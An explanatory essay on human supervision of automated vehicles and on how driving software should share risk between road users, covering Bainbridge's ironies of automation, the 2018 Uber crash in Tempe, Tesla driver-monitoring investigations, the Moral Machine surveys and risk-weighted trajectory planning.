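Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), decades before robotaxis existed. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators in a control room watched automatic equipment. She argued that designers often think of operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them, yet leave them every task the designers can't work out how to automate, including taking control when the equipment fails.

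Taking control depends on skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a novice in an emergency, when the job needs more skill than usual. The first supervisors of automated plants had run them by hand, but their successors would lack that experience. Similarly, people who learn to drive in cars that do most of the steering will have little practice steering themselves.

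Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. A driver who looks up from a phone at 70 mph doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She cited experiments by Norman Mackworth, in which people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the next, so her conclusion is a bit too strong for his results. But the double steps came every few minutes, whereas good driving software may go for months between dangerous mistakes.

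Bainbridge saw a deeper problem in asking people to check a computer that engineers installed because it does the job better than people. The operator can't follow the computer's calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Someone in the driver's seat can see that the car isn't slowing for a pedestrian, but not that the software has misclassified her as a vehicle.

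Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events, regular practice at manual control, and automatic responses to failures that develop within seconds. She also thought the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice at taking over.

### Experiments on overreliance and takeover time

In *Humans and Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) named several ways in which people and automation work badly together. Misuse is relying on automation too much, such as by failing to monitor it. Disuse is ignoring it or switching it off, often after too many false alarms. Abuse is automating a job without regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result. By these definitions, a driver who watches a film on the motorway instead of monitoring her car is misusing the automation, but the manufacturer may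 also have abused it by giving her a job that few people could do.

Parasuraman had already measured overreliance in a laboratory experiment with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, published in 1993. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it kept switching between high and low. People whose only task was to watch the gauges did much better, so overreliance seems to depend partly on having something else to do, which in a car is often using a phone.

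Other experiments have measured how long drivers take to resume control. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 people in a motorway simulator that prompted them to take over when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. The median was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6 seconds for those who had been reading. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 600 feet in 6 seconds, and about half a mile in the time the slowest driver took.

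People would probably hurry more in an emergency, but hurrying can lead to worse decisions. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds acted sooner, but their decisions were generally worse.

In both experiments, the car alerted the driver when it needed help. A driver-assistance system may make a mistake without warning, so the driver must notice that something is wrong before beginning the process that the researchers timed.

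### When better software makes a car more dangerous

A simple example with invented numbers shows how these effects can combine. If a system makes a dangerous error every $m$ miles, and its driver catches a share $c$ of those errors, an uncaught error will occur on average once every

$$\frac{m}{1-c} \text{ miles}$$

Suppose the system errs every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99.9% of the errors. One error then goes uncaught every million miles. The company improves the software until it errs only every 10,000 miles, but the driver pays less attention and catches 95%:

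$$\frac{1{,}000}{0.001} = 1{,}000{,}000 \qquad \frac{10{,}000}{0.05} = 200{,}000$$

The software makes a tenth as many errors, yet five times as many go uncaught. The driver's lapse is understandable, because someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have had to correct the old system every month but has to correct the new one only about every ten months. To match the old safety level, the driver would have to catch 99% of the errors. If the driver still caught only 95%, the software would have to make just one error every 50,000 miles.

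The example shows that a regulator can't approve new software by assuming that drivers will supervise it as well as they supervised the old version. It doesn't show that the company should remove the driver. Without one, an error would go uncaught every 10,000 miles, so even an inattentive driver makes this car 20 times safer.

A supervisor can also add errors. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In one of Uber's early test incidents, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. The operator may still have prevented a worse crash, so the number of takeovers alone doesn't show how much supervisors help.

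### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental automated driving system, with one operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence of events.

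| Seconds before impact | What the software concluded or did | What the operator was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down, having glanced away about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternated between a vehicle and an unknown object, sometimes standing still and sometimes travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
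| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle, at first standing still, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's lane; recognised an emergency but held back from braking | About to look up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel | Steering left |

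The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to expect them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

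Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres, so they programmed the software to wait one second after detecting an emergency. During that second, the software checked the hazard and calculated another path. The operator could take over, but nothing alerted her. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it slowed the car gently and sounded an alarm, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

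Rough arithmetic from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the delay would have achieved little unless Uber had also let the car brake more sharply, as it did after the crash. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph with about 70 feet left. Stopping in that distance would have required steady braking at around 0.9 g, close to the most the car could manage on that road. Uber capped the software's braking at 0.71 g. Braking that hard from the start would have reduced the impact speed to about 20 mph, but Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. Within that limit, a car that began braking at once would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

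The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere and the brakes couldn't prioritise between the systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, but closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it. In this emergency, an ordinary XC90 would probably have protected Herzberg better than the test car did.

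Uber expected the operator to make up for these gaps. The NTSB calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid her or reduce the impact. The operator was looking towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had looked down at the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but this was inconsistent with the tablet's records.

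The NTSB calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", its term for inadequate monitoring of an automated system. This explanation seems incomplete, since she put the phone in the console before the trip began. But she had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and that experience can make a forbidden distraction seem safe. The report cites research showing that people are less likely to notice failures when failures are rare.

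Uber did little to prevent it. Until autumn 2017, it put a second employee in each car to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. Uber gave her an award for her performance in late 2017. It had reason to know the problem was common, because it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phone use between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Uber's automated-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

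The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking active and cut the cars' top speed from 45 mph to 25. A new camera system alerted operators who looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.

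Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). ABC15 reported that, under the agreement, the conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. The criminal penalty thus fell on the operator, although her employer had chosen the braking limits and removed her colleague.

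### Tesla's drivers as supervisors

Uber's operator was a trained employee with a camera pointed at her. Tesla's customers do a similar job without a three-week training course or a supervisor who might look at the recordings.

In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating Teslas that had struck stopped emergency vehicles while using Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 American cars because Autopilot's controls didn't do enough to prevent misuse, according to Digital Trends. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but carried out the recall. Its software update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver, and allowed the car to suspend automatic steering for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing crashes in updated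 cars and the agency's own tests.

A crash in Fullerton, California, that June shows the behaviour the agency was worried about. A Tesla hit a parked police car at the scene of an earlier crash, and an officer had to jump out of the way. Police said the driver admitted using his phone while the car was in self-driving mode, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver using self-driving mode slammed into police cruiser in Orange County* (2024). Police didn't confirm which system he was using or whether it was active.

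NHTSA's investigation had focused on a monitor that measured the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, which couldn't detect whether the driver was looking at the road. Since 2024, Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. This is a better measure of attention, but according to Tesla's manual, the monitoring won't activate in poor light, when something covers the camera, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. Digital Trends describes a driver in large sunglasses who was filmed apparently asleep at about 100 km/h in British Columbia, with two children in the car.

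Drivers can also learn to keep attention warnings from escalating without watching the road more closely. In a study that IIHS published in 2024, 14 people who were new to Tesla's cars used Autopilot for a month, driving 12,161 miles with it and triggering 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. About half the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the car to register. Over time, the drivers learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they also looked away and did other things more often around the time of the warnings. The sample was small and the car used the older type of monitor, so the result may not apply to Tesla's current cameras.

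In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, to an engineering analysis, the stage before a possible recall. The agency is examining whether the system detects when glare, dust or something else has impaired its cameras, and whether it then warns the driver properly. The upgrade followed nine crashes, one of them fatal. This investigation is also about supervision, because a driver who clearly sees a hazard may wait for the car to brake, not knowing that its cameras have missed it.

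Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove at freeway speed into closed lanes on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* reports that flares and cones marked the closure, and that the 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on?* reports that the highway patrol didn't say whether the system had been engaged throughout. Investigators haven't independently confirmed that it was active on impact.

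The same uncertainty affects a crash in Texas in June 2026, when a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) says the car was using an automated driving feature, but this seems to come from the driver's statement to sheriff's deputies, as TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) explains. A driver who has hurt someone has a reason to blame the software. The Fairfield driver's account is less self-serving, because he also admitted to being asleep, but only the car's records can show what it was doing.

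If those records confirm his account, they will raise the separate questions of why the car drove through flares and cones and how it could keep driving with a sleeping person at the wheel. If they show he had switched the system off, the crash will not be evidence about Tesla's software.

Sukheja's *California man crashes into police car after falling asleep* quotes Tesla's website as saying that Full Self-Driving works "under your active supervision" and that its features "do not make the vehicle autonomous". The highway patrol also holds the driver responsible. No monitor will stop every driver who is determined to cheat it, but Tesla's messages to its customers have been inconsistent. When someone asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using the system, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it depended on the surrounding traffic. SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving'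 Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* adds that Musk promoted one update as "nagging" drivers less. Germany's transport ministry called the system's name misleading, and Tesla has offered to call it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe.

Nobody outside Tesla can say how often supervision fails. A member of Congress has cited 43 videos of sleeping Tesla drivers, but the videos can't establish a rate because they leave out drivers who stayed awake. Crash reports would help if they were complete. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025 with driver assistance verified as engaged. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. The drivers may have been unresponsive, since some driver-assistance systems stop the car when a driver ignores repeated warnings, or the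 software may have failed. Outsiders can't tell which because Tesla redacted the crash narratives and software versions as confidential.

### Tests for a supervisor's job

A company that relies on a human supervisor should have to show that ordinary people can do the job. Its test participants should resemble the eventual supervisors and should have used the system long enough to get bored.

Supervisors need enough time to respond. The company should compare the time between a visible mistake and a crash with the time a slow supervisor needs, because an average response time doesn't show how long the slowest people take. If the mistake leaves three seconds and one supervisor in ten needs five, the arrangement will fail regularly. Lower speeds can help, which is one reason Uber's later limit of 25 mph made sense. Bainbridge thought that failures developing within a few seconds required a reliable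 automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said, nobody should build the plant.

Human supervisors need to know when the software is failing. In Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of the object ahead for more than four seconds, but the operator heard an alarm only when it was too late to act. An earlier warning would have been more useful, but if the car sounded one for every object it couldn't classify reliably, people would soon learn to ignore the warnings. The company therefore has to find out how many warnings people will tolerate and whether those warnings cover the most important failures.

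Supervisors' attention also has to be measured. Uber had a rule against phones, but a rule doesn't show whether supervisors are paying attention. A company could test this by staging failures on a track without telling its experienced users when to expect them. Out of 100 staged failures, a supervisor who catches 99% would miss about one, and one who catches 95% would miss about five. Collecting 100 real errors from a system that errs every 10,000 miles would take a million miles of driving and might injure someone. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer deliberately made to fail more often in normal work, so these exercises belong on a track or in a simulator.

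Supervisors also need the authority to act early. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and to leave lesser software errors alone. An operator who follows that instruction has less time to prevent a crash. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because otherwise the operators switched to manual control. The managers presumably saw this as disobedience, but it kept the operators in practice. A company should be able to show that supervisors won't lose pay or standing for taking over as a precaution, even if it proves unnecessary. Remote staff need the same protection, and a connection fast enough for their tasks.

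If people can't pass these tests, the company can swap the roles so the person drives and the software monitors. Automatic emergency braking already works this way. It can miss hazards and brake for things that aren't there, but boredom on a long quiet drive isn't a problem for it. The driver also keeps practising the skills needed in an emergency.

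## Decide who settles how risk is shared between road users

A supervisor with two seconds to react can't work out how to divide danger between a passenger and a cyclist, and a robotaxi has no supervisor aboard. So someone decides this months earlier, by choosing what the software should avoid and how much it should give up to do so. A car divides danger between people whenever it passes a cyclist, which it may do many times a day. Public debate has concentrated instead on rare crashes in which the car is bound to kill someone.

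### Surveys about unavoidable crashes

The debate draws on the trolley problem, a thought experiment by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the driver can steer it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the driverless version, a car must either run into several pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, put cases like this to Americans in six online surveys of 182 to 451 respondents each. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives it would save.

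Far fewer people wanted to own such a car. Respondents who imagined riding with a family member rated how likely they were to buy one on a 100-point scale. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for a car that minimised deaths. People also disliked the idea of a law requiring the sacrifice. Their median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 21 when they imagined that the government had imposed such a law, compared with 59 without it.

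Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want others to ride in cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save other people, but want their own car to protect them. A law is the usual remedy, but here it might put people off buying cars that would have prevented many ordinary crashes.

This worry seems serious, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose driverless cars are 80% safer than human drivers and cover 30% of the miles in a country where human drivers alone would kill 40,000 people a year. On those miles, driverless cars would kill 2,400 people a year instead of 12,000. If a sacrifice law deterred a tenth of the buyers, driverless cars would save 960 fewer lives a year. The law could make up for this only by preventing 960 of the 2,160 deaths that the remaining driverless cars would cause, which is implausible if real dilemmas are rare.

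The argument applies less clearly to robotaxis, because passengers don't buy them and may never ask how they would behave in a dilemma. The answers also date from 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car, and the researchers warned that attitudes might change.

### The Moral Machine

In June 2016, the same three researchers and several colleagues opened the Moral Machine, a website to collect opinions from around the world. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

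In each session, a visitor saw 13 unavoidable crashes and chose which of two groups should die in each. The groups could differ in nine ways: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Several of these varied at once, so the researchers used conjoint analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how much each one changed a group's chance of being spared.

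The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, so visitors spared the young about three times out of four. Visitors had weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for keeping the car on its course.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found that they fell into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mostly of Latin America, France and territories once under French control. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had an unusually strong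 preference for sparing women and fit people. Visitors from poorer countries and from those with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

### Objections to following the results

Visitors to the website knew exactly who was in each group and who would die. A real car has only a list of objects with estimated positions and speeds, and it can misidentify them. Uber's software in Tempe never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, so a rule about which pedestrians to spare couldn't have helped. The website also left out the option of slowing down, although Webber (2019) says in *Driverless cars* that engineers regard stopping as the safest response to any emergency.

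Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reply in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020) that they simplified the scenarios on purpose, because with realistic crashes nobody could tell which detail had influenced an answer. This is a good defence of the experiment, but a car would still lack the knowledge it needs to act on the results.

The sample is also a weakness, because visitors to the website chose to take part. The researchers concede that the data may not represent any country's population, but they are somewhat reassured that the national differences match cultural differences other researchers had already found. That suggests the answers weren't random, though a representative sample might still give quite different figures.

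The website also made people choose whom to save. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray instead asked whether cars should save children, save elderly people or treat their lives equally, and about 80% of respondents chose equal treatment. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the word "kill" appeared in both unequal options but not in the equal one. When Bigman and Gray used more balanced wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half their questions.

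Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had moved sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Most still favoured the young. On social status, however, the most common answer was equal treatment, even though visitors' choices in the crash scenarios had favoured people of high status. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices. I trust the result on status more than the one on age, because visitors had to move the slider away from its starting position to choose equal treatment.

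None of this answers the deeper objection that a popular choice can be wrong. In *The Immoral Machine*, John Harris (2019) reconstructs the project as an argument and rejects every step. In his account, researchers discover what the public prefers, persuade owners and manufacturers that cars programmed to follow those preferences have the best solutions, and treat public agreement as a moral licence for cars to kill people outside in order to protect those inside.

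He discusses the English case of *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), in which two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy to stay alive. Many people sympathised with the sailors, but the court convicted them of murder.

In their 2020 article, Awad and colleagues accept that experts should settle such trade-offs, not a public vote, though they don't answer Harris by name. They want those experts to know what citizens prefer so that the experts can break ties or prepare for anger when they go against public opinion. Harris's objection largely doesn't apply to this modest use of the data. But the more ambitious version wasn't his invention. The 2018 paper expressed the hope that machines would "unerringly follow" the moral preferences a community settled on. The last step of his argument is harder to attribute to the researchers, since visitors slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over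 passengers.

### The German rules on dilemmas

In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission, which also wrote the licensing rule on reducing harm, published rules for such crashes. The seventh puts human life above animal life, as visitors to the Moral Machine did. The ninth forbids distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or sex when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids trading one victim off against another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, people who help create the risk may not sacrifice people who don't.

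The Commission's ban on using age conflicts with one of the strongest preferences people expressed on the website. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that adopts the ban will have to justify it when a car kills a child to spare an adult, but they don't claim that the Commission must drop it.

The ban still allows a car to be especially careful around children. A child beside the road is more likely than an adult to run out, so the car has reason to slow down even if it counts both lives equally. The ban would apply only if the car could no longer avoid hitting someone and had to choose whom to hit.

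Under the Commission's eighth rule, a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation, including how the people involved behave. Such a choice therefore can't be clearly standardised, or programmed in a way that is ethically beyond question. A court can judge a human driver afterwards and may decide that someone who killed one person to save several acted unlawfully but wasn't to blame. The Commission thought engineers couldn't turn such a judgement into a general instruction.

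This is a sensible reason not to write a special program for choosing victims, but the car will still end up selecting between them without one. If its brakes fail in front of two groups of people, the planner will score the available paths using penalties that engineers set for ordinary driving, then take the one with the lowest score.

### Small risks on every trip

Awad and colleagues describe a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Moving away from the truck puts the cyclist in more danger, while moving away from the cyclist endangers the car's own passenger more. Neither shift is likely to hurt anyone on a given day, but over millions of miles, how much room a fleet's cars leave on each side helps determine who dies.

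In one thought experiment, human drivers kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One driving program would reduce the deaths to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both cut total deaths from 100 to 20, but the second saves only one cyclist.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a way to make such choices explicit. Their software generates many possible paths and estimates, for each path, the risk to every road user nearby. The risk to person $i$ is

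$$R_i = p_i H_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of a collision and $H_i$ is the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software estimates harm from speed, mass, the angle of impact and whether the person has a vehicle around them, using a model fitted to American crash records. It deliberately ignores age and sex, as the German Commission would want.

It then gives each path a risk cost:

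$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

The weights $w_B$, $w_E$ and $w_M$ set how much each consideration counts. $J_B$ is the average risk, so minimising it minimises the total. $J_E$ is the average gap in risk between pairs of people, and $J_M$ depends on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. With $n$ people,

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i, \qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|, \qquad J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}$$

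The exponent $\gamma$ shrinks the last term, which would otherwise outweigh the others because it ignores probability. The responsibility discount, $J_R$, gives less weight to the risk to someone who created the danger. In normal driving, the software adds costs for lost time and discomfort before it picks a path.

### Passing a cyclist beside an oncoming car

Suppose a robotaxi with one passenger is about to pass a cyclist as another car comes the other way. It can pass close to the cyclist or move out towards the oncoming car. The numbers in this table are invented, and the costs are in units of 1 in 100,000. $\gamma$ is 50, and nobody gets a discount for responsibility.

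| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collision | 10 in 100,000, with the cyclist | 10 in 100,000, with the oncoming car |
| Harm in a collision | Cyclist 0.8 | Passenger 0.5, oncoming driver 0.5 |
| Risk to each person | Cyclist 8, others 0 | Passenger 5, oncoming driver 5, cyclist 0 |
| Average risk, $J_B$ | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Inequality, $J_E$ | 5.33 | 3.33 |
| Worst harm, $J_M$ | 1.43 | Almost 0 |
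| Cost if only total risk counts | **2.67** | 3.33 |
| Cost with equal weights | 9.43 | **6.67** |

With the same software, road and estimates of danger, the taxi passes close to the cyclist if only total risk counts, but moves out if the weights are equal. Over a million such passes, the first policy causes 80 units of harm, all to cyclists, and the second causes 100 units, none to cyclists.

Equal weights can also lead the taxi to choose a path that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Suppose another path leaves the passenger and the oncoming driver with a risk of 5 each, as the wide pass does, but also gives the cyclist a risk of 5. The inequality term falls to zero, so the path scores 5 for total risk plus 1.43 for the worst harm, or 6.43. That is lower than the wide pass's score, so the taxi would prefer it. Philosophers call this kind of problem the levelling-down objection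 to equality. Someone would have to notice the problem to correct it, which in this example could be done by doubling the weight on total risk.

The value of $\gamma$ matters just as much, although it looks like a technical detail. If $\gamma$ were 1, the worst-harm term would be 80,000 for the close pass and 50,000 for the wide one, and the risks would hardly affect the decision.

Geisslinger and colleagues also include a ceiling, the maximum acceptable risk. The software may choose a path above the ceiling only when no acceptable path exists. If the ceiling were 4 in 100,000 for any one person, the taxi could make neither pass and would stay behind the cyclist, if that was safe enough. People who disagree about the weights might still agree on a ceiling, and it delays the passenger only briefly.

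The discount for responsibility is more troubling. It gives less protection to people who break traffic rules, partly to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. The girl in Santa Monica had crossed away from the crosswalk, so a strict version might have counted her safety for less, although deterrence is unlikely to work on a nine-year-old. Geisslinger and colleagues never let the discount reach 100%, and they acknowledge that software can't easily distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger. They also give drivers of motor vehicles a small share of responsibility however well they drive, because heavy, fast vehicles are more dangerous.

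### Tests in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their software with equal weights through 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the risk to its own car, and a planner that ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Compared with the selfish planner, their software put other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk and its own car at similar risk.

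Geisslinger and colleagues think the simulated crashes broadly confirm this pattern, except that road users outside the car, taken together, suffered about as much harm under the new software as under the selfish planner. The researchers attribute this to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of crashes. They may be right, but the crashes were the more independent test, because the lower risks were calculated with the same model whose estimates the software was trying to minimise. The other road users also never reacted to the car, so the researchers switched off the responsibility term.

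Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that this approach still assesses risk only from the car's point of view. A car that cuts in from another driver's blind spot may have a clear view of her while she does not know it is coming, so the manoeuvre is riskier from her position than from the car's. Their planner estimates the risk from both positions, taking into account how predictable the car's movements will be to other people.

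They tested it in 683 simulated scenarios with three settings: a selfish one that minimised risk from the car's own perspective, an altruistic one that considered only other road users' perspectives, and one that averaged the two. Compared with the selfish setting, the averaged setting raised the car's risk score by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the score of every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting had the worst overall result, because it put the car in a lot of danger for little extra benefit to others.

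Taking other people into account didn't always make the car more cautious. In one merging scenario, it sped up to take a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't. The other vehicles again followed fixed paths, and the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because good models of it don't yet exist. Both studies show that engineers can shift risk away from people outside the car while leaving those inside only modestly worse off, but they don't show how many injuries this would prevent on a real street.

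### Who should choose the weights

At present, manufacturers mostly decide how risk is shared between road users. Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, the manufacturer has to define the criteria for acceptable risk. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, two of whom work for the car-parts suppliers Bosch and ZF, think that setting such criteria requires negotiation across society (*Risk Management Core*, 2024). They leave that task out of their own proposal, a method for managing risk once somebody has set the criteria.

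Manufacturers understand their software best and can correct it quickly. But their revenue comes from passengers rather than cyclists, and surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that customers prefer to be protected first. Lawsuits from injured cyclists give manufacturers a reason to protect cyclists too, though probably only after someone is hurt. If manufacturers keep deciding how to divide risk, a regulator should at least make them disclose how they do it and report injuries separately for passengers, pedestrians and cyclists, as Waymo already does for pedestrians and cyclists.

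Owners could choose instead. Geisslinger and colleagues think that different countries or even individuals may want different weights, and they treat user choice as important, but they also say that all road users should agree on the settings. It is hard to see how both could hold for the cyclist in the example, who has no say when the owner sets the car to favour her own safety and who bears the added risk. An owner may reasonably choose a slower trip or a smoother ride, but a limit should stop her from making herself safer by putting other people at greater risk. The same limit should apply to a passenger in a robotaxi.

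A legislature can represent the cyclist as well as the passenger, and legislatures have long divided risk between them. A speed limit, for example, trades some people's safety for other people's time. German law requires drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when they pass a cyclist in a town. If the road in the example were too narrow for that, the rule would settle the case without any weights, because the car could not legally pass. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving also made the Commission's ban on weighing personal features a legal requirement.

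Lawmakers are better placed to set outer bounds than to choose $w_E$ or $\gamma$, which they would probably do poorly and few voters could check. They could specify features the software may not use, a minimum passing distance, and a ceiling on the risk to any one person. Engineers could then adjust the weights within those bounds. This would satisfy Moor's demand that people decide how to rank their values, without asking a parliament to approve a cost function. The bounds may have to differ between countries. Awad and colleagues expect cars that give jaywalkers less protection to be more acceptable in the Netherlands and Singapore than in the United States, Sweden or Britain.

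Some companies train a neural network on recordings of human driving instead of writing down weights. The network learns the distance people usually leave a cyclist, and with it the trade-off that distance implies. This may turn out fairly well, since Tolksdorf and colleagues cite evidence that human drivers accept some risk to themselves for the benefit of others, much as their averaged setting does. But people also squeeze past cyclists when they are late, and the network could learn that too. Awad and colleagues point out that when a machine makes biased decisions, it can be hard to tell whether the bias came from its own procedure or from the people it learned from. They also see no reason to copy a frightened driver's reflexes when engineers can program a car to do what people would choose on reflection.

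Nobody can find a rule about age or sex by reading such a network, so a regulator would have to enforce a ban on using those traits by testing how the car behaves. It could run thousands of simulated passes that differ only in the cyclist's apparent age, sex or clothing, and measure whether the car leaves a different gap. It could also require a separate program that checks every path the network produces and rejects any that comes too close to a cyclist. The car would then still drive like the people the network learned from, except where lawmakers had set a stricter rule.

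## Set where the car may drive and what it does when it cannot cope

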